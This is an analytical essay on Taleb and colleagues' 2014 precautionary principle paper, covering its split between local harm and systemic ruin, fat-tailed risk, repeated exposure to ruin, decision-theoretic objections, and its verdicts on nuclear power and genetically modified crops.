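# Local harm and systemic ruin in Taleb's precautionary principle

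## How the 2014 paper separates local harm from systemic ruin

The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding about unproven dangers. Whoever proposes a possibly dangerous action must show that it is safe, and opponents do not have to show that it is harmful. A well-known official wording is in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which governments adopted in 1992. Under that declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

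Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, start from this wording and try to specify when the principle applies. They object that some people invoke it to justify any act of caution, while others dismiss it altogether, usually on the grounds that nothing is ever totally safe and that progress needs risk. In their own version, which they call non-naive, the principle is decisive only where harm could be systemic and ruinous. They leave all other harm to ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis, which weighs gains against losses, each multiplied by its probability. Precaution can still count there as one consideration among several. They think, for example, that there was a good precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was in.

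The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle covers serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective countermeasures. Taleb and his co-authors apply their principle to fewer cases, but drop the cost test in those cases.

The paper has five authors. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former derivatives trader who teaches risk engineering at New York University (NYU) and wrote *The Black Swan*. Rupert Read is a philosopher at the University of East Anglia, and Raphael Douady is a mathematician at the French national research centre, CNRS. Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam work at the New England Complex Systems Institute. Taleb and colleagues issued the paper in a working paper series of NYU's School of Engineering and posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 17 October 2014. Their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, still lists it as under revision, and it is unfinished in places.

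### Can the harm spread, and can anyone undo it?

Local harm is limited, stays where it starts, and leaves the wider system able to recover. Systemic harm spreads through connections and can reach the whole system.

Taleb and colleagues use road accidents as an example of local harm. Critics of precaution argue that people take a risk every time they cross a road, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to stay at home. Taleb and colleagues answer that a pedestrian's mistake harms only the pedestrian. One road death does not cause others, and it may make the neighbours more careful. A country's road deaths are therefore the sum of many separate events, none of them large enough to change the total much.

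*The Precautionary Principle* uses the 2008 financial crisis as its example of harm that spreads. Financial firms had grown more dependent on one another in the late twentieth century, so a shock that might once have stayed local passed from firm to firm around the world. Economic figures had been so steady since the 1980s that economists called the period the Great Moderation, but according to the paper, this stability hid the system's weakness. Taleb was already making this complaint while the crisis was unfolding. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), he describes a friend who bought a leveraged package of subprime loans because "30 years of history" showed the trade to be safe.

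Whether harm spreads is a separate question from whether it is permanent. Ruin is a loss from which the system cannot recover. A gambler who has lost his whole fortune cannot return to the game, and an extinct species does not come back. Taleb and his co-authors give ruin its own rule because small risks of it accumulate when people take them repeatedly, and because they treat the harm as effectively infinite.

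Whether an event counts as ruin depends on whose loss one is counting. A death on the road is ruin for the person who dies but not for the population, which carries on. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, arranges those who can suffer ruin in layers, from a single person through family and friends up to the whole ecosystem. The 2014 paper is about public policy, so it deals with ruin at the top layers, not with the risks people take with their own property, which are theirs to decide.

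### Thin tails, fat tails and fragility

The tails of a distribution are its far ends, where the extreme outcomes lie. When the tails are thin, no single event can dominate the total, but when they are fat, one extreme event can outweigh all the others combined.

Taleb explains the difference with heights and wealth. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unusual, the most likely explanation is that each is 2.05 metres tall, and certainly not that one is 4 metres and the other 10 centimetres. If their combined wealth is $36 million, one of them probably has about $35,999,000 and the other about $1,000, rather than half each. One unusual person is therefore enough to produce an extreme total for wealth, but not for height.

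The same goes for events over time. Taleb and colleagues note that it is practically impossible for a single day to account for 99% of a year's heart attacks. But in a portfolio of derivatives tied to British interest rates, Taleb found that close to 99% of the variation over twenty years came on the day the European Monetary System collapsed.

Appendix B of the 2014 paper puts the boundary between thin and fat tails at what mathematicians call the subexponential class. Take two independent losses from the same distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one loss is no larger than $x$, and $F^{*2}(x)$ the probability that the two together are no larger than $x$. The distribution is subexponential if

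$$\lim_{x \to \infty} \frac{1 - F^{*2}(x)}{1 - F(x)} = 2$$

The numerator is the probability that the two losses together exceed $x$, and the denominator is the probability that one given loss does. The ratio is 2 when the only realistic way for the total to exceed a very high $x$ is for one loss to exceed it alone, since either loss could do so. The exponential distribution, by contrast, is thin-tailed. With an average loss of 1, its ratio is $1 + x$, so the pair is 21 times as likely to exceed 20 as one given loss. When the pair does exceed 20, it is usually because two fairly large losses add up to more than 20, not because one exceeds it alone.

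The subexponential condition describes only very large totals. Adam Merberg objected on his blog to the paper's statements that the largest loss dominates the sum. Taleb replied in *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* that the claim was always meant "for large enough values of x", and with that qualification the mathematics is right. But Taleb also argues in the reply that the ratio of sum to maximum does not change as losses accumulate, which is not true in general. Taleb's own later book shows that if the average loss is finite, the largest loss's share of a growing total shrinks towards zero. So subexponential tails mean that a disastrous total, if it comes, most likely has a single cause. Only still fatter tails guarantee that one event will eventually outweigh all the rest, as the 2014 paper claims of tightly connected human systems.

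A thing is fragile if harm grows faster than the size of the shock. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as much as a fall from one metre, and one big stone does more damage than the same weight of pebbles thrown one by one. *The Precautionary Principle* argues that everything that can break but has not yet broken must be fragile in this sense. Its example is a coffee cup on a table. Millions of earthquakes are recorded every year, and if each one wore the cup down in proportion to its strength, the cup would not last long. Small earthquakes only make it wobble, but a large one would smash it. Scale therefore matters a great deal in separating local harm from systemic ruin. The paper holds that a little pollution does not call for the precautionary principle, because it does disproportionately less harm than a lot of pollution.

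### The paper's two tables

Taleb and colleagues say that their first table encapsulates the paper's central idea. Its twelve rows contrast standard risk management, in the first column, with the precautionary approach, in the second. Several rows describe the harm, which is localized, recoverable and thin-tailed with independent factors in the first column, and systemic, irreversible and fat-tailed with interconnected factors in the second. Other rows describe the right response, such as cost-benefit analysis in the first column and avoidance at all costs in the second. The last two rows concern origins, and they put things that evolved through bottom-up tinkering under standard risk management and things that people engineered from the top down under the precautionary approach.

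The features in the right-hand column don't always occur together. "The Precautionary Principle" attributes mass extinctions to meteorite impacts and volcanoes whose gas, ash and dust spread through the air and the oceans. Those events were systemic, irreversible and fat-tailed, but they were not engineered.

The second table is more precise. It combines two distinctions to make four boxes. Its columns are labeled local and systemic exposure, where exposure means how much of the world could be affected.

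| | Local | Systemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I: safe | II: safe, but calculate the risks |
| **Fat tails** | III: safe, with rigorous risk management | IV: the precautionary principle applies |

The principle applies only to the fourth quadrant. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, Taleb calls this quadrant the gist of the paper and genetic modification a subplot that was absent from the first version. He adds that a rational objection in a particular case would have to show that the tails are thin or that there are no systemic effects, so that the case belongs in another quadrant.

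Taleb drew the first version of the quadrants in 2008 to map where statistics can be trusted. One axis already separated thin tails from fat tails, but the other separated yes-or-no decisions from decisions where the size of the outcome matters. An investor with only his own money at stake could fall in the fourth quadrant, which combined fat tails with decisions of the second kind. Taleb's advice to him was to stop relying on statistical claims or to cap his possible losses. In the 2014 paper, the second axis separates local from systemic harm, and the advice is much stronger.

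In 2008 Taleb grouped cases whose probabilities he did not know with fat-tailed ones, the more dangerous class, for decision-making. He gives a reason in his later book. One huge deviation shows that tails are fat, but no number of quiet days can show that they are thin unless one understands the underlying process very well. The tails of a new technology will therefore usually count as fat by default, so its classification will depend mostly on whether harm can spread.

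### Can connections show that a risk is systemic?

Taleb and colleagues write that science can "robustly determine whether a risk is systemic" by looking at how a system's connections would carry harm, even when nobody knows what the specific harm will be. Their sorting of risks depends on this claim. If a ruinous harm shows up in the data only after it has happened, they have to use the structure of the system, rather than data, to place it in the fourth quadrant.

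We can tell that a bank's failure would hurt the banks that lent to it without knowing what would cause the failure. "The Precautionary Principle" similarly argues that mountains, deserts and oceans stop most disturbances in nature from spreading far. Even large forest fires are small compared with the planet. The paper argues that modern transport and trade have removed many of these barriers.

Finance is a fair test of the claim, since researchers have studied bank networks in detail and Taleb and his co-authors use the 2008 crisis as a prominent example. Some of that research supports the claim. In the model in *Mapping systemic risk* (2014), a few banks have very many links and most have few, so the number of links per bank is fat-tailed. The number of failures that follow a single shock then has a similar distribution. In that model, at least, one can infer something about the tails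 from the network's structure.

But high connectivity alone does not show that harm will spread through a whole system. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) includes a study of a sample network built to resemble a real interbank market. Networks with the same average connectivity amplified an initial shock very differently, and more connection did not always mean more contagion. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) explains how this can happen. Bankruptcies can cascade across the whole network only if the banks weak enough to fail when a neighbour fails are linked in a cluster. When there are few links, these weak banks are scattered and failures stay local. Adding links connects them and makes global cascades possible. Beyond a certain point, though, each bank has spread its lending so widely that one default rarely bankrupts it, and cascades become less likely again.

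Whether links between banks make a network safer also depends on the size of the shock. According to the survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a network in which every bank spreads its liabilities equally over all the others is the most resilient if shocks are mostly small. If large shocks are likely, it is best to have no links at all, because the links that spread out a small loss also pass on a large one.

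These findings are hard to reconcile with the paper's unqualified claim that interdependence raises the probability of ruin, "ultimately to the point of certainty". They weaken the connectivity test less, because it depends only on whether global harm is possible. A network that absorbs every ordinary shock may still collapse under an extraordinary one, so global harm can be possible even where cascades are rare.

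On this reading, the connectivity test counts too many risks as systemic, because most things in a connected world could pass on a large enough shock. Taleb and his co-authors rule out familiar actions, such as scratching one's nose, because nature has survived trillions of small variations. But this doesn't help with actions that have no track record, which are the ones in dispute. To sort those, one has to know roughly how big the shock could be, how much each part of the system can take, and what carries the harm, since loans transmit default and flights transmit disease. Taleb and his co-authors hoped to do without such specifics, even fairly coarse ones. The connectivity test looks sound as a way to find out where harm could travel, but it isn't enough on its own to settle which risks are systemic.

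### Where the criteria come apart

Suppose the connections are known. There is still the question of whether spreading, irreversibility and fat tails come together, as the first table suggests.

Taleb and colleagues argue that independence and thin tails separate local harm from systemic ruin. When impacts are local and independent, they write, the central limit theorem guarantees that the total is thin-tailed. This theorem states that the sum of many independent quantities, suitably scaled, approaches the bell curve. But as Taleb explains in the 2020 book, it requires the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) to be finite. Without finite variance, the sums can settle into other distributions that are fat-tailed. Even with finite variance, only the middle of the distribution may come to look like a bell curve, while the far tails stay fat. Appendix B of the 2014 paper defines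 the subexponential class for independent variables, so independence can't rule out fat tails.

An insurer's clients might own unconnected factories, a few of them worth thousands of times more than the rest. No fire can spread from one client to another, but one fire can cost more than all the others in the insurer's history. Independence alone therefore doesn't protect the insurer. The protection comes from the limit that the 2014 paper includes in its definition of local harm, since losses with a limit always have finite variance. Even then, the protection is slow, because the average loss becomes stable only after a great many claims. Taleb calculates that an average that takes 30 observations to steady under the bell curve takes about 100 billion under the kind of distribution in which 20% of people own 80% of the land.

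Irreversible loss does not require fat tails. Hunters can wipe out a species one animal at a time, even if no single kill matters much and the yearly totals are quite regular. The fragility argument in *The Precautionary Principle* is meant to rule out such cases, on the grounds that systems that keep their structure recover from small impacts, so the impacts don't add up. But the coffee cup example shows only that surviving things can withstand the small shocks they have already been getting. It doesn't show that they can withstand a new small shock that arrives faster than they can repair themselves. The paper's warning about actions that look small and local but have systemic consequences seems to partly address this problem.

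Harm can also spread and have fat tails but still be recoverable. The 2008 financial crisis is arguably an example, since individual firms were ruined but the financial system as a whole survived.

The second table repairs part of this. It separates how fat the tails are from how far the harm spreads, which sensibly places the insurer in the third quadrant, where losses are local and fat-tailed and the remedy is rigorous risk management. But the table has no axis for whether the harm can be undone, perhaps because it was adapted from a map for statisticians, who didn't need one. A crisis like that of 2008 therefore falls in the fourth quadrant, under the precautionary principle, although elsewhere in the paper the principle is for "total irreversible ruin". This is easy enough to fix by using the fourth quadrant as a first screen and then asking whether recovery is possible in each case.

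The hunted species is a harder case because the screen misses it. One kill doesn't spread to the next, so a strict reading would put the hunting in the first quadrant, while a looser reading would put it in the second because it goes on across the animal's whole range. Both quadrants count as safe in the paper. To get the right answer, one has to widen the scope (the set of actions judged together) from a single kill to all the hunting, and neither table has a rule for how wide to go.

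## Why the paper will not weigh ruin against benefits

For risks in the fourth quadrant, where harm is systemic and fat-tailed, Taleb and colleagues hold that no benefit justifies any chance of ruin, however small. They argue that small risks of ruin accumulate and that ruin is infinitely bad. They often mix these two arguments, but either could be right without the other, and each has a different flaw.

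### Small risks, taken again and again

Suppose that each exposure (each occasion on which people take the risk) carries a probability $p$ of ruin, independently of the others. The chance of surviving $n$ exposures is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of ruin by then is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Taleb and colleagues use 1 in 10,000 as their example of a small risk. At that risk per exposure, the chance of ruin reaches one half after about 6,930 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 50,000. The chance also approaches 100% for any other fixed risk above zero, but at a different rate.

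Earlier gains can't make up for ruin, because ruin is an absorbing barrier, a level at which a process stops for good. If gamblers repeatedly stake all their money on a fair coin toss that either triples it or loses it, each toss multiplies their average wealth by 1.5. Someone who looked only at the average would therefore recommend every toss. After ten tosses the average is almost 58 times the starting stake, but only one gambler in 1,024 still has any money.

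People often defend a risk of ruin by saying they will take it only once. Taleb and colleagues answer that if the risk was reasonable once, it will be just as reasonable the next time. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

That is too strong, because the formula assumes that $p$ stays the same. Repetition alone doesn't make ruin certain if the risk falls fast enough. If engineers halved the risk at each exposure, starting from 1 in 10,000, the risks would add up to 1 in 5,000 over infinitely many exposures, and the total chance of ruin couldn't exceed that sum. Real risks may not fall that fast, though, since nobody can learn from an extinction.

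The formula also assumes that the exposures are independent, and with a new technology they often aren't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology carries a 1% risk of ruin at every use, and a 90% chance that it carries none. The risk at the first use is 0.1%, and with that number the formula gives a long-run risk of 100%. The correct long-run figure is 10%, because a harmless technology stays harmless however often people use it, though a 10% chance of ruin is still appalling.

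Survival is also evidence of safety in this case. After 100 safe uses, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 10% to about 4%. Taleb and colleagues call inferring safety from past survival the Russian roulette fallacy, and they are right when the risk is very small. If the dangerous version carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 per use, 100 safe uses would only lower the chance that the technology is dangerous from 10% to 9.9%.

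Treating every risk of ruin as inevitable has a more basic problem. Meteorites and volcanoes leave some risk of ruin whatever people do. If that risk never falls, the formula makes eventual extinction certain under every policy, but a policy can still change how long we have. The average wait is 10,000 years at a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, and a million years at a risk of one in a million.

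The repetition argument is a good reason to judge the whole series of exposures and not just the next one, but it doesn't show that we should stop weighing ruin against benefits. A society willing to accept a 1% chance of ruin in total could take a risk of 1 in 10,000 about 100 times and then stop. Few people would want to accept even that much risk, but setting a lower limit would still involve weighing ruin against benefits.

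### If ruin is infinitely bad

The infinite-harm argument applies even to a risk taken only once. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so a loss that lasts forever counts as infinite harm. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

The paper treats ruin as an infinite loss but assumes that gains are finite. A permanent benefit added up over an endless future is also infinite, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no answer. Treating the loss as infinite is also hard to reconcile with the paper's argument about repeated risks. If humanity faces a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year from other causes, it can expect to last about another 10,000 years. Extinction today would then lose about 10,000 years of human life, an enormous but finite loss. The loss would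 be infinite only if the yearly risk kept falling towards zero, and the repetition argument assumes that it doesn't.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss leads to strange conclusions. A one-in-a-million chance of ruin and a one-in-two chance count as equally bad, because both have an infinite expected loss. A safety measure that reduced the risk from one in two to one in a million would then be worth nothing. Bartha and DesRoches, in *The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment*, describe a similar problem with habitats. If saving a large region and saving a small one both have infinite value, standard decision theory ranks them equally. Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010), in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, argue against using infinite values in environmental decisions.

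Taleb and colleagues sometimes treat ruin as a very large loss rather than an infinite one, and weigh it in the ordinary way. They write that where tails are thin, a rise in the probability of ruin from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-30}$ is not very worrying. If the loss were infinite, this risk would be as bad as any other. When they discuss the psychology of risk, they also say that people should multiply probability by consequence, and they defend strong reactions to small probabilities because the product can be large.

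### Can ruin come first without being infinite?

One repair drops infinity but still puts ruin ahead of everything else. Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, rank options roughly as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Their rule picks option $B$ over option $A$ if

$$P(\text{ruin} \mid B) < P(\text{ruin} \mid A)$$

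The rule compares ordinary costs and benefits only if the two probabilities of ruin are equal. A one-in-a-million chance of ruin now ranks as better than a one-in-two chance, as it should.

Two options rarely carry exactly the same chance of ruin, so ordinary benefits would hardly ever matter. The rule would reject a cure for every cancer if the cure raised the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, finds it very hard to believe that this is the correct way to rank risky options. But he accepts that the rule may be useful in practice when people know too little about the probabilities to do a standard calculation.

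Stefánsson's main objection concerns the line between catastrophe and ordinary harm. Suppose a government decides that a certain number of patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe. Its experts agree that without a lockdown the number would be at most one below that line, and the government is about to decide against a lockdown because the economic gain outweighs the harm. Then its least trusted expert predicts one more patient, which would reach the line. Under the rule, no economic gain could now justify avoiding the lockdown. If the government makes the line vague instead, the rule either permits choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, or forbids every option.

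This objection may not apply to extinction. Stefánsson grants that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, which would make the line between them a real one. This helps Taleb and colleagues with their central case, but less with their wider definition of ruin in nature as an irreversible end to life "at some scale", because scale comes in degrees.

Another repair is to ignore risks that are small enough. In an earlier paper, *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves that two natural ways of doing this have drawbacks, given some fairly weak further conditions.

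Suppose first that the rule ignores small differences in risk, say those below 1 in 10,000. Technologies A, B and C carry risks of ruin of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in 10,000, and the riskier ones are more useful. The rule ranks B above A and C above B, since each difference in risk is too small to count. But the difference between A and C is large enough to count, so the rule ranks A above C, which makes the ranking circular.

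Ignoring all risks below a fixed threshold avoids the circle. But a regulator could then approve each of a hundred chemicals and still have to forbid the hundred together, because their small risks add up even if the chemicals don't interact. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess together everything they will ever approve, which Stefánsson points out is impossible. The repetition argument is about the same accumulation.

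Defenders of precaution sometimes reply that their principle is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. This reply may not help, because Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends similar results by the philosopher Martin Peterson to such cases.

The simplest repair is to treat ruin as a very large but finite harm. If ruin would be a billion times as bad as the expected benefit is good, the risk is worth taking only if the probability of ruin is below about one in a billion. Taleb and colleagues could fairly object that nobody can show that a new technology is that safe, but someone who weighs ruin against benefits can refuse the gamble for that same reason. Treating ruin as a finite harm therefore supports most of the verdicts they want. They would have to give up the claim that benefits can never count, which matters most when the benefit is itself protection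 from ruin.

### Which possibilities count?

If the mere possibility of ruin is enough to forbid an action, any action can be forbidden, because someone can always imagine how it might lead to ruin. The philosopher Neil Manson called this version of precaution the catastrophe principle and compared it with Pascal's wager, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Pascal's wager recommends Christian belief because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The standard objection is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to avoid future harm and rewards those who follow the evidence. Manson argues that a precaution might likewise lead to catastrophe in the long run, and that nobody can ever rule this out.

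Taleb and colleagues don't discuss Manson, but they answer two related objections. One is that precaution would have us act as if the Loch Ness monster existed, since nobody has proved that it doesn't. They reply that the monster could harm only people in or near Loch Ness, so the precautionary principle wouldn't apply even if it were real. This reply works for the monster but not for an invented threat to the whole planet.

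The other objection is that scratching one's nose might end life on earth, as a butterfly in China is supposed to cause a distant storm. Taleb and colleagues reply that this kind of chaos occurs in systems with only a few variables. The earth has a vast number of small-scale variables for every large-scale one, and a small disturbance grows only under specific conditions. This is a better reply, because it requires a mechanism for the harm. Their appeal to nature's long survival is arguably weaker than it looks, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

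Rupert Read, one of the five authors, addresses the problem more directly in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. He says precaution is for real threats, not for mad ones such as a vengeful Giant Pumpkin, and draws on Wittgenstein's point that doubt needs grounds. Read accepts that no algorithm can separate mad threats from credible ones and leaves this to judgement.

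Other defenders of precaution say more about what makes a threat credible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as an analogy or a precedent. This seems the right sort of test, but Turner and Hartzell point out that it can be too strict. Requiring more evidence before a threat counts makes the principle less useful when the science is uncertain, which is when its defenders most want it.

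Any test for dismissing far-fetched threats is also hard to reconcile with the argument that ruin is infinitely bad. We can ignore an extremely unlikely threat if its harm is finite, but if the harm is infinite, the probability has to be exactly zero, and a far-fetched threat is still possible.

### When doing nothing is also dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because it requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, and regulation carries such risks too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Taleb and colleagues restrict their principle to ruin, so most of Sunstein's cases fall outside it. The difficult cases are those where both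 action and inaction could end in ruin.

The blogger Alan Forrester presses this point in *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper*, using an argument from the physicist David Deutsch, who calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism". Forrester says the principle assumes that our present knowledge is basically good enough. He argues that this knowledge is full of mistakes, some of which could destroy civilisation, and that the only protection is to get better at finding and solving problems. His example is the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population. He thinks we should learn to manipulate genes partly to stop such events. But Europe recovered from the Black Death, so it wasn't ruin in the sense that matters here. A large meteorite would be a better example.

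Taleb and colleagues have a reply that Forrester doesn't discuss. They recommend removing whatever causes the danger and building barriers that stop shocks from spreading, so that people can experiment and fail locally. They warn against adding something new to prevent harm, because its side effects may create a new systemic risk. An appendix lists medical treatments that did unexpected damage, such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. These examples show that testing can miss serious side effects, but not that new remedies tend to cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues say that most of the drug risks they discuss were local.

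Removal is good advice when people are causing the danger. Read's example is climate change, where the first step is to emit less greenhouse gas. He argues that we don't need a precise forecast to see this. If the climate models are unreliable, the outcome could be worse than predicted as well as better, so doubts about the models are a reason for more caution.

The 2014 paper makes the same point with probability curves. If ruin lies four standard deviations (a measure of spread) below the average outcome on a bell curve, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 30,000. If the spread doubles and the average stays the same, the chance rises to about 1 in 44. With fat tails, the chance is higher even before the spread doubles.

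But this works only if the average outcome is safe. Suppose we are already heading for ruin, with the average outcome two standard deviations past the point of no return. The chance of ruin is then about 98%, and doubling the standard deviation reduces it to 84%. A dying patient can reasonably try an untested drug for the same reason.

Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that may hit the earth, and only a new technology could deflect it. Stopping a human activity or putting up barriers between countries wouldn't help. Suppose also that the asteroid carries a 1% chance of ruin, and that the technology would eliminate this but add a 0.1% chance of its own. We would use the technology if we treated the harm of ruin as finite, or if we ranked options by their probability of ruin. If we treated the harm as infinite, we couldn't choose between the options, because both would be infinitely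 bad. A strict ban on added interventions would leave us with ten times the risk we would face if we used the technology.

Where barriers are impossible, Taleb and colleagues allow actions whose global harm scientists have carefully evaluated. But they also demand near-certainty that an action is safe, and there may not be time to reach it before an asteroid hits. Read would look for a third option that is safer than either danger. That is worth doing because people often present two bad options as the only ones when there are others, but sometimes there won't be a third option.

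Such choices needn't involve exact numbers. Stefánsson discusses solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by technical means. It would probably make a climate catastrophe less likely, but it might cause some other disaster that nobody has foreseen. He thinks a decision-maker could still reasonably judge that the reduction in one risk outweighs the increase in the other.

Taleb and colleagues are right to distrust that judgement, since the risks of a new remedy are often harder to estimate than those of the threat. It makes sense to try removal and barriers first and to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the remedy. But if only a new technology could stop the threat, its proposers should have to show that ruin is clearly less likely with it than without it, not that it is almost certainly safe.

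## Sorting nuclear power, engineered crops and pandemics

In 2014, Taleb and four co-authors applied their precautionary principle to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and reached opposite conclusions about the two. In 2020, Taleb and two of those co-authors applied the same principle to the new coronavirus.

### Nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues accept that a reactor accident can do great harm and that some nuclear waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. They still leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because researchers have studied meltdowns, radiation leaks and waste extensively, and the damage from local use would fall far short of global. Their condition is that the people doing the analysis are careful and that the public can trust them.

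Taleb and colleagues would worry about "an unseen risk" from nuclear power in large quantities and invoke the precautionary principle. They name no threshold, and say only that direct analysis should determine how small the quantity must be for the threats to stay local.

It isn't obvious how quantity alone could make the harm systemic. A meltdown in one country doesn't set off a meltdown in another, so a thousand reactors would have more accidents than ten, but each would still be local. Quantity would matter if the reactors shared a hidden fault, or if their waste built up until it contaminated something that everyone depends on. The paper relies instead on its general point that harm grows faster than the dose, but a regulator can't use that to decide how many reactors are too many. A regulator who approves one plant at a time will also judge each risk to be local, which is the same problem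 of scope as with the hunted species.

Taleb discloses in the paper that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, paid him to lecture on risk in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. The payment is relevant because the paper's verdict on nuclear power is fairly lenient, though only for small quantities.

### The case against engineered crops

Taleb and colleagues see a systemic risk in even small amounts of engineered crops, largely because plants, unlike reactors, reproduce. An engineered crop can cross with its wild relatives, and once the genes have mixed, nobody can separate them. Taleb and colleagues add that nobody tests the ecological effects empirically before release.

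Their second concern is health. In 2014 engineered varieties made up almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans in the United States, and corn goes into many processed foods as syrup, oil, starch and meal, so an error would reach nearly everyone. The paper criticizes the US Food and Drug Administration for judging an added protein from limited existing knowledge, without examining how the protein interacts with the rest of the plant's chemistry.

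Farmers also plant the same crop over huge areas. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of such monoculture with the nineteenth-century potato famine. They think traditional crops at least have a long evolutionary record, and that engineering removes this safeguard. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it can spread. An engineer who puts a fish gene into a tomato skips that stage, and the new tomato can quickly become a large share of the whole crop. They compare this with pathogens such as HIV that jumped from animals to people and are more dangerous because they evolved in a different host.

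Crossbreeding, shared food and monoculture are all ways harm from engineered crops could spread. Only the argument that these crops skip selection gives a reason to expect a harm big enough to matter, so the case against them depends heavily on it. The potato famine doesn't support that argument, because the potatoes that failed were traditionally bred.

Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccines because they see no systemic risk in them, and antibiotics as long as they are used on a local scale. They barely argue for this, and it is hard to reconcile with what they say about food. Billions of people receive the same few vaccines, so an undetected flaw would reach them all, just as a flaw in engineered corn would. If vaccines don't count as systemic because their side effects can't pass from one person to another, then corn syrup doesn't either. The exemption makes sense if a risk is systemic only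 when the harm spreads by itself, but that would also rule out most of the health argument against engineered crops, and the case would depend on the ecological argument. Antibiotics are harder to call local because resistant bacteria travel, and the paper's own appendix lists resistance among their side effects.

### What the critics dispute

The philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue rejects the category "GMO" itself. In *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015), written for the Genetic Literacy Project website, he argues that it lumps together products with nothing relevant in common. Some engineers insert a gene from another species, while others only switch off one of the plant's own. Breeders can sometimes get the same trait through mutagenesis, which uses radiation or chemicals to cause thousands of random mutations, and the law doesn't treat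 the result as genetically modified.

Roundup Ready corn, for example, tolerates one herbicide because of an inserted gene, while Clearfield corn tolerates another because of mutagenesis. Tagliabue asks why anyone should fear the first and not the second. Traditional breeders have also produced a toxic squash, a celery that gave people rashes and a poisonous potato called the Lenape. He wants regulators to assess each new variety separately, however it was made. In *The necessary "GMO" denialism and scientific consensus*, he also calls it a misjudgement to claim that engineering is always safe. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, make a related complaint that the Cartagena Protocol, an international biosafety agreement, singles out organisms with new gene combinations from modern biotechnology, whatever the risk of the product.

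The corn example is hard to answer because mutagenesis isn't slow local selection either. If engineered corn is dangerous because it skipped that stage, Clearfield corn should be too. Taleb and colleagues could accept this and extend the principle to any variety that growers multiply faster than selection can test it, since they write that selection works only up to a certain rate of change. But the principle, which was supposed to be narrow, would then cover much of ordinary modern plant breeding. Assessing one variety at a time, as Tagliabue wants, also has a drawback. Small risks can add up, as Stefánsson found with approving chemicals one by one.

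The neurologist Steven Novella answered an earlier draft of the paper in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He accepts that people should tolerate essentially no risk of extinction, but doubts that engineered crops pose one. He argues that ecosystems have many mechanisms that restore balance, so unintended harm is likely to be local and finite. He thinks invasive species are far riskier than engineered crops, but says that even an ecosystem they devastate settles into a new equilibrium. Novella compares introducing a new crop to falling one foot, and argues that many such falls don't add up to a fall of 100 feet.

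Taleb and colleagues say much the same about small impacts in their argument about fragility. In their argument about ruin, though, the chance of disaster accumulates rather than the damage. Taking many small risks does no harm unless one of them leads to ruin, and the disagreement is about whether any engineered crop could do so. Novella sees no scientific reason to think that transferred genes are inherently risky.

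The risk expert David Ropeik found hardly any evidence of ruin in the paper. In an essay that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted in *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs through a precautionary lens*, he writes that the case rests "largely on speculation", along with a handful of mostly suspect studies by known opponents of engineered crops. He points out that none of those studies predicts anything like ruin.

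Later evidence has mostly supported the critics. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the engineered foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. Genes had spread from engineered crops to wild relatives, as Taleb and colleagues expected, but the reviewers found no case where this had demonstrably harmed the environment.

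### Roulette, potatoes, carpenters and famine

A clean record would not reassure Taleb and colleagues, who regard inferring safety from past survival as the Russian roulette fallacy. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats twenty or thirty good years as proof. But a player of Russian roulette knows that the gun is loaded, and Novella and Ropeik question whether there is a comparable danger here.

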